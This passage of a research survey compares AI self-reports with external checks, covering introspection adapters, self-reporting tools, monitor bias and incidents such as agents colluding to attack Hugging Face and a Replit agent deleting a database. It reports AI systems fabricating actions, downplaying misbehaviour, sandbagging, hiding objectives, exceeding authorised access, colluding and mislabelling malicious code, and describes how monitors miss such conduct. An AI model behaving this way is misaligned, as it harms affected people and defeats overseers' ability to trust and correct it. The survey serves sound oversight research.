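In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a separate adapter to get models to describe behaviours they had learned. The method has four steps.

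1. Start with one base model, and make several hundred copies. Train each copy to have a different known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. Write a description of each behaviour in the first person.
3. Train a single adapter on all the copies, so that adding it to any of them makes that copy describe its own behaviour.
4. Show the adapter pairs of reports, one more accurate than the other, and train it to prefer the accurate one.

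Developers can then add the adapter to a new model derived from the same base and ask that model about behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data. Training the copies takes a lot of compute, but developers only have to do it once, and questioning each new model takes little.

The main test used the AuditBench models, which had been trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour. An investigator agent questioned each model using one tool, then could guess the hidden behaviour up to ten times. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that read the model's internals reached 44%.

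The adapter's real lead may be smaller. A later version of Sheshadri and colleagues' paper reports a 58.0% success rate for its best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings and the target model continues them as plain text. That version doesn't include the adapter, so the two weren't compared directly. The investigator also succeeded in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation alone, because habits like flattery show up in almost any exchange.

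Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since wrong guesses aren't penalised. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often the adapter would report one in a model that has none. Shenoy and colleagues say this happens a lot. On models without the behaviours it was trained to report, the adapter tends to falsely report behaviours from its training examples, especially when they add it to the base model itself.

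Ten earlier detection methods had failed to reliably identify two models that had learned to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers reported some form of deliberate underperformance, only about twice the 15.8% rate for other models that didn't have the behaviour. The adapter also didn't describe the specific behaviour correctly, but it might help a developer decide which model to examine first.

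The most revealing case is a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The trained model had 52 related behaviours and had learned to conceal its objective. In answer to 100 questions, it admitted to 2 of the behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that it had picked up without direct training. But it never disclosed the objective behind all of the behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

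One possible reason is that the adapter was trained on models that each had a single behaviour to describe, not on models with an objective connecting many behaviours. An auditor could perhaps infer the objective from the 16 behaviours, but the self-report wouldn't have stated it.

Like the trained copies that Li, Guo and colleagues used, a model with an adapter isn't strictly checking itself. But the adapter seems to draw on information the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed direction at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and a single direction could hold little of the answers itself. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the reports show privileged access.

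### Whether models report themselves without practice

In the experiments so far, someone asks the model a direct question. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter instead gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour while they worked, and let the models decide when to use it. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and none had special training for the task.

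The tests covered three kinds of misbehaviour: letting a hint sway the answer to a maths or science problem, using a hint presented as leaked material, and tailoring advice to a personal characteristic such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each full session and judged whether the model had misbehaved. On average, the models reported themselves in about 16% of the cases where GPT-5 judged that a report was warranted.

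Requiring models to use the reporting tools at least once raised the number of reports to 87% of the number of cases that warranted one. Promising models a better evaluation for using the tools raised it to 147%, because they also filed reports when GPT-5 had found nothing wrong. Both changes therefore increased reporting without making the reports a better indicator of misconduct.

Models played down serious misbehaviour when they reported it. Across all the conditions, they reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high, and labelled 474 of them "low". No report was labelled "high severity". In at least one case that GPT-5 rated high, a model reported itself but called the problem minor, so Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models never report their most serious misbehaviour seems too strong. However, a reviewer who reads only the reports marked "high" would still miss all of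 these cases.

These figures also depend on GPT-5's standards. If a 68-year-old asks for financial advice, a good adviser may take their age into account, but the study counts this as bias. The study also instructed GPT-5 to assume that a hint had influenced a model if the answer matched the hint and the model showed no reasoning. Some of the missing reports may therefore not be due to reluctance.

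The models' choice of reviewer was more suggestive. When they could report to an AI or to a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead, although the tool descriptions differed only in the reviewer's title. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for lenient reviewers. The models could also have judged the problems too minor to send to the most senior reviewer.

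The small coding agent in *Truthgate* disclosed its failing tests every time, but those were plain facts about work it had just finished. Models seem more likely to disclose a concrete failure than to volunteer that something improper influenced them. Training can probably increase disclosure. Golchin and Wetter cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to flag their own misconduct and found that less of it went undetected.

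### Does this carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted?

Developers mostly want to know about behaviour that arises by accident, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that implanted behaviour may be easier to find. They trained each model on one behaviour in a short, separate stage, and such training tends to change a small and recognisable part of the model's internal representations. A habit that develops gradually alongside everything else a model learns could be spread more widely through those representations.

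An adapter might learn to report only how a model differs from the base model, and so miss anything the base model already did. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by treating each of two AuditBench models as the base and training a new adapter on copies of it, without ever teaching the adapter to report the hidden behaviour. The adapters described that behaviour in 8% and 10% of their answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, these models never described it. In these tests, then, adapters could sometimes report a behaviour the base model already had, though much less often than a new one. The researchers had implanted these behaviours too, so the test doesn't show whether adapters can report behaviours that nobody implanted.

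Performance also falls when the new behaviour is unlike the training examples. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct descriptions of new but similar behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. A larger model did better, but the gap between the two sets of results suggests that an adapter partly learns which kinds of answer are likely. Adding harmless role-play to the training examples also made adapters report fewer harmful traits, perhaps because they had learned that many models have none.

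In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) traced some of this weakness to memorisation. With 520 training models, the adapter soon learned to recognise each one, and further training made it slightly worse on new models. The researchers created extra examples by averaging the weights of pairs of training models and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. On the hardest group of models, the gain was less than half a point.

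Averaging can only recombine behaviours that someone has already implanted. Boëlle and colleagues also say that adapters remain difficult to apply to models changed by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This is a serious limitation, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily and it is a common source of accidental cheating.

The word-count experiment is the best evidence in the other direction, because the false counts came from reinforcement learning and the model confessed to them. But the task stated the required counts, so the model could compare its text with an explicit instruction. A model that has gradually come to favour one company or flatter its users may not have broken any instruction it would list.

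It is also hard to train models to report accidental habits, because the training needs correct descriptions of the habits, and someone has to discover them first. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, avoid this problem by asking questions they can answer by running the model many times. For example, they ask the model whether a certain edit to a prompt would change its answer, then make the edit and check.

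Even strong models made simple errors on questions about their own behaviour. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem whose answer was 623, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

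Reinforcement learning on questions like these improved the overall scores of three open models, including on kinds of question they hadn't practised. The improvement didn't depend on a model answering about itself. A trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. Zeng and colleagues also used self-reports in audits, where they gave an auditor some useful hypotheses to test, but the benefit was small and varied with the setting.

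## The same action judged by its author and by an outsider

The most direct way to compare a self-check with an external check is to apply both to the same work. A model writes an answer or takes an action, then the model and an outsider each judge it, and researchers compare both judgements with the truth.

### Asking a model to try again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them without new information. Each model answered a question, criticised its own answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

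The reviews did fix some mistakes. When the researchers used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right, its score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. The models' main weakness was telling which answers needed fixing. Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction because they used the answer key in this way, which is an external check.

Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Reviewing their own answers lowered the models' accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 tests on school maths. In one maths test, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, raising its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points.

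Whether a review helps depends partly on how good the first answers were. If a is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers it fixes and h the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Suppose a review fixes 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses 3, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. The review breaks even at a starting accuracy of 87.5%.

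Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They estimated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept producing answers until the checker accepted one. Self-checks helped least, and checks by models from other families helped most. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

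A separate self-check brings only a small benefit partly because some models already check themselves while they work, which leaves less for it to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The first answer may already include most of the gain from self-checking, so the small benefit of a separate check doesn't mean that self-checking is useless.

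### Do models favour their own work?

A self-check could also be lenient because the model prefers its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and the models tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Training that made models better at recognising their own summaries also made them favour those summaries more. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels.

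A judge that prefers its own answer isn't always biased, since that answer may be better. Even when it is worse, the judge may have chosen it because the question was too hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a judge favours its own poor answers with how often it favours equally poor answers from another model.

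In newer models, much of the preference disappears under controls like these. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. The elements were already written, so a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave other models' selections. But judges in general rated some of those selections highly, and two judges barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings falling on two neighbouring scores. After the researchers controlled for both, no overall self-preference remained.

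Judges still scored selections labelled "your own selection" higher on average (about 4.9) than those labelled as another model's (about 4.5), regardless of who had actually made them.

Self-preference persists in some kinds of task. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each author's mistakes were. This may reflect a blind spot rather than favouritism, since a model that misreads a scan when answering is likely to misread it again when checking.

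When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 89%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that this position bias, too, has almost disappeared from the language models used as judges in 2026.

### The same patch in two conversations

These studies mostly compare different pieces of work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the work the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI using three formats:

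- **Fresh context.** A user's message in a new conversation contains the patch or action, and the model rates it.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn.** The work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them for correctness. The project's tests determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. It therefore ranked a failing patch above a working one about 11% of the time in the same turn, compared with 1% in a fresh context. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

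Khullar and colleagues' fresh-context score is surprisingly high. When Kaddour and colleagues had fresh agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex judge that model's patches, the AUROC was only 0.58. The two studies chose their tasks and collected their ratings differently, but the lower score shows that a fresh context doesn't guarantee a good check. Khullar and colleagues' result is better evidence of the damage done by the conversational format than of how well a fresh copy will do.

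Models also often judged dangerous actions more leniently when the actions appeared as their own. In one test, researchers planted comments in a program's code that encouraged unsafe changes, then kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when they appeared as the models' own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

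Telling a model in a fresh context that it wrote a patch had little effect. Its average ratings usually stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to no one. Chae and colleagues did find that labels matter, but their labels shifted scores by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Stated authorship seems to have at most a small effect, while placing a model's own work in its own turn of the conversation can have a much larger one.

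The bias was strongest when a model rated output it had written and that output appeared as its own earlier action. Both conditions usually had to hold. GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a fresh context, and in the coding tests the bias was usually weak or absent when another model's patch appeared in the rater's own turn. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made, but they didn't identify the mechanism in the models.

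### Why tests on other models' work overrate a self-monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, usually from other models or from people, because they can label the examples once and reuse them. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the formats that had misled GPT-5, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the formats were harmless, but the deployed monitor would be rating its own patches.

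Suppose a monitor blocks any patch it rates below 5 out of 10. In testing, it gives four failing patches from another model ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and blocks them all. In deployment, it writes four equally bad patches itself and rates them two points higher, at 4, 5, 5 and 6, so it blocks only one. Raising the cut-off to 7 would catch the other three, but it would also block any good patch rated 5 or 6.

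A developer can avoid this by testing the monitor on actions it has just taken itself. Copying the work into a new conversation also removes most of the problem, but it takes more compute because the model has to reprocess the transcript instead of reusing stored results.

The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on short tasks, and many of the dangerous actions came from situations designed to provoke them. The bias may be larger or smaller in current agents that work for hours, but a developer can measure it by running the same comparison.

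### An observer that shares the model's weights

But in a fresh context, the model loses access to the internal numbers it computed while doing the work. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an attempt to keep that access without having the assistant judge itself. The researchers gave an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, a third role, the observer, alongside the usual user and assistant. Someone can question the observer at any point in a conversation. It uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the same internal numbers, but the questions and its answers stay out of the assistant's context, so they don't affect what the assistant does next.

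The observer's training had three main parts:

1. **Predicting behaviour.** The researchers sampled five responses to a prompt. Another model wrote questions about what the responses had in common, with answers that fitted at least four of them. The observer learned to answer after seeing only the prompt.
2. **Explaining behaviour.** The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to sound like a disappointed museum educator. They then removed the instruction and trained the observer to answer questions about the response.
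3. **Reasoning about changes.** The observer predicted how often a behaviour would occur after a specific edit to the prompt. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p was its prediction and y the measured rate. If the true rate was 20%, predicting 30% would earn 0.99 and predicting 90% would earn 0.51. It also answered multiple-choice questions about what the assistant would do.

The first two parts used about 50,000 examples. Between steps, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep responding as it had before.

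They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour by the assistant that weren't in the observer's training. These were agreeing with a user against its own earlier judgement, giving false answers to questions with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks, falsely claiming to be human or to have run code, and skewing estimates to favour a good cause. To label cases of the first kind, they asked the assistant whether someone in a story was in the wrong, with and without telling it the user's opinion. A case counted as misbehaviour if the assistant had a stable view of its own but gave the user's opposite view in at least four of five attempts. The assistant's answer might be just "Yes", which gives a reader of the transcript little evidence for judging whether it misbehaved.

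| Check | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with similar training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Larger outside model, GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation decoder | 0.796 |
| Fresh copy of the assistant reading the transcript | 0.793 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
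| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The observer's lead was largest on hidden agreement with the user and on skewed estimates. An outsider did just as well when the evidence was in the text. For example, on false claims about being human or running code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the observer 0.984.

Nemotron 3 Super scored only 0.562 on these claims, although any capable reader should be able to recognise many of them. A lack of privileged access can't easily explain missing something visible in the text, so this is further evidence that the observer's training suited the outside models poorly.

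The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 also depends on the answer format. The scores in the table come from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer without reasoning first. When both models reasoned and then stated a percentage, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The third part of the training had raised the observer's score in this format from 0.719. Someone who can see only a model's written answers would therefore have little reason to prefer the observer on accuracy, although GLM-5.3 is much larger and would probably cost more to run.

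There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tested only one model, and its transcripts contained no separate chain of thought, which might have helped an outside reader. The coding test had just 40 cases. The researchers didn't test models that had learned hidden objectives in training, though detecting such objectives is one of the main reasons to want such an observer. All the tests had a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether the observer's longer explanations are accurate.

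Training the observer also affected the assistant. On new transcripts from the retrained model, asking the assistant gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776 and almost as good as the observer's 0.899. This is useful, but if the observer's training can affect the assistant, bad habits in the assistant might also affect the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

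### How sharing weights can both help and hurt

Khullar and colleagues found that a model judges its own work better in a fresh context, while the observer did better with access to the original conversation. Both can be true because the original conversation provides useful information but also biases the judgement.

A software patch contains most of the information needed to judge it, so a fresh copy loses little by starting a new conversation, and it avoids the bias. A one-word answer may hold few clues about whether the user's opinion changed it, so the internal numbers matter more. On 400 such cases, asking the original assistant gave an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.608 for a fresh copy and 0.697 for GLM-5.3. Staying in the conversation helped here even without special training.

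The observer probably succeeded mainly because its training also rewarded accurate answers about the assistant, which the models in Khullar and colleagues' study hadn't practised giving. Similar training without a separate role raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.877, and the version with the separate role reached 0.907. The two versions also differed in other details, so the additional 0.03 may not come entirely from separating the roles.

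Checking in a fresh context is therefore safer when the work can be judged from the text. To detect an influence that left no trace in the text, a check with access to the model's internals may be worth having, if developers have trained it for that purpose and tested it on the model's own behaviour.

### Two checks can miss the same bad actions

Developers can use both a self-check and an external check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bad actions, and the self-check misses 20% of them while the external check misses 30%. The number that go undetected depends on how much those misses overlap.

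| How the external check does on the 200 actions that the self-check missed | Bad actions that escape both |
|---|---|
| Misses 30%, the same as its overall rate | 60 |
| Misses 60% | 120 |
| Misses all of them | 200 |

In the first row, the misses are independent, and the second check cuts the number of escapes from 200 to 60. In the last row, the misses overlap fully, so the second check catches nothing new and may add false alarms. Each check's overall miss rate is the same in every row, so to find out what a second check adds, a developer has to measure how often it catches bad actions that the first one missed.

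Using a different company's model as the checker doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

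Shared errors matter because a model often checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. If the checker makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, it approves the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and found that these judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

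These figures come from multiple-choice exams, so they don't directly measure the overlap between two monitors looking for misconduct. Two models might share a false belief about the law but notice different signs of cheating. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that a model from another family is still usually a better checker than the author. A check that works differently, such as running the program, is more likely to catch what both models missed.

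### When the outsider is wrong

An independent checker can still be weaker than the system it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in solutions to very hard maths problems. It studied three models as checkers of their own and each other's work, and the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, couldn't find the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with judges that compare answers with their own. These judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark a right answer wrong whenever their own answer is wrong.

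Human experts can have this problem too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors in it, and after they corrected these, Astra's answers to all of those problems were right.

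*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. It attributed 86 of these results to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%.

Arithmetic shows why this happens more as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and the answer key on 95%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 69 of every 1,000 problems. Of those, only the key is wrong on 49, only the model is wrong on 19, and both are wrong on one. A grader who always sides with the key will therefore usually be wrong when the two disagree.

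The external check is still valuable in this example because it narrows 1,000 problems to 69 that need a closer look. But its result shouldn't be final. Someone has to examine the disagreements using better evidence, as the physicists did when they reworked their solutions. Rechecking only the disagreements also can't reveal a mistake that the model and the answer key share.

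## What deployed systems and outside audits have shown

In everyday use, there is usually no set of correct answers to check an AI system's self-reports against. People discover a false report only if they compare it with other evidence, such as a log, a restored backup or another company's security records.

### Code that o3 could not have run

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model supplied a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a Python program. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on a laptop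 of its own.

Transluce knew that the models' claims to have run code were false because the models had no tool for running it. It conducted some of the conversations manually and used another model to generate many more. OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models did.

Transluce suggested that one cause is that the software removes the model's chain of thought from the conversation between turns, so a model asked how it got a number can't reread the reasoning that produced it. That would explain why the model lacks the answer, but not why it fabricates one instead of saying so. A general tendency to make claims may contribute. OpenAI's system card for o3 notes that the model makes more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones, though this result comes from questions about facts, not about the model.

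Transluce's study shows that asking the model a second time is a poor check, because the model often defended its first claim by making up more. Transluce was searching for false claims, so the study can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. Lemkin described the events in public posts, and Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and apologised.

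The agent's account of the deletion was partly right. When Lemkin questioned it, it admitted deleting the data without permission, which he could confirm by checking the database. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Its explanation that it had "panicked" may be confabulation, though nobody has produced evidence either way.

The second statement was the most dangerous because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. One attempt to restore the data was enough to test it.

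This account shows that an agent can admit an action and still misreport its consequences. Because it comes from one user on one project, it can't show whether Replit's agent was worse than others. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from live databases, which protects the live data whether or not the agent reports accurately.

### Obstacles left out of the report

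A report can also mislead by omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that its two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

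The improvement doesn't show whether the instructions led the models to report obstacles they already knew about or to look for ones they had overlooked.

Omissions are harder for a user to catch than false claims. A user who reads "I ran the tests" can ask to see the results, but one whose report doesn't mention that a file was missing has no reason to ask about it. OpenAI could count the omissions because its tests included known obstacles.

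### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a given software security flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them left messages for one another on a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

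Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. Activity records can be unreliable, so it helped to have more than one. The investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

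OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and neither finding depends on what the agents said about themselves.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. To study this, METR had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

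| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When limited to one reason per agent, the model picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

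The agents' earlier conduct supports METR's reading. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They held back because they expected a grader to check how they got the answers, so stealing an answer key would have helped them little.

### What the agents' own words revealed

The agents' reasoning was most useful for showing what they knew. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Without that text, an investigator might have wondered whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test.

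The agents often judged their own conduct correctly, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. No agent alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, and others raised their concerns on the message board. Voluntary reporting was also rare in Golchin and Wetter's tests.

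The agents' reasoning was less dependable on matters of fact. They feared a grader that OpenAI had never set up. The agent that founded the main message board also misjudged its own role. When it saw others posting, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. METR could see from the order of the messages that the others were following that agent's example.

Agents were less honest when writing for outsiders than in their working notes. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The same model wrote candid working notes at about the same time, so those notes would have been a poor guide to whether its public description was honest.

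METR could read the raw reasoning only because OpenAI had kept and shared it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning text, which may be part of why the agents wrote so openly.

### When the investigator's tools share the problem

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens. METR therefore used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers.

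These assistants made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The assistant that wrote up the falsely labelled code change didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second assistant to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

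This differs from the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because the assistants were reading other agents' work in a separate conversation. A new conversation doesn't remove a tendency to accept the transcript's framing. METR found no case in which an assistant deliberately misled it, but says it might have missed one.

The investigators could correct some of this by reading passages themselves and tracing messages to their authors. But they say they are still less certain of what happened than they would be if the incident were small enough to study by hand.

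Their access also widened over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. A later set of 1,196 included transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. Only a set chosen the second way can show what share of the agents on the board took part.

METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to cover both questions after serious incidents. For now, the account of the causes comes from OpenAI, which later reviewed the model's reasoning and found that the model had cheated and probed the surrounding systems more as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

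### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had external checks in place, and several of them worked as detectors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the company's failure to act on them. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
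| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The software server failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

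The main break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the 13th and disclosed the attack on the 16th, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen login details that each had found.

In June, the on-call staff correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize how significant the message board was. A more accurate detector would not have fixed either problem.

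No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning closely enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on the coding agents its staff used, much more than on research tests like this one. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for, so their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

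OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had been in place in June, it might have mattered more than a better monitor.

### How closely laboratories watch their own agents

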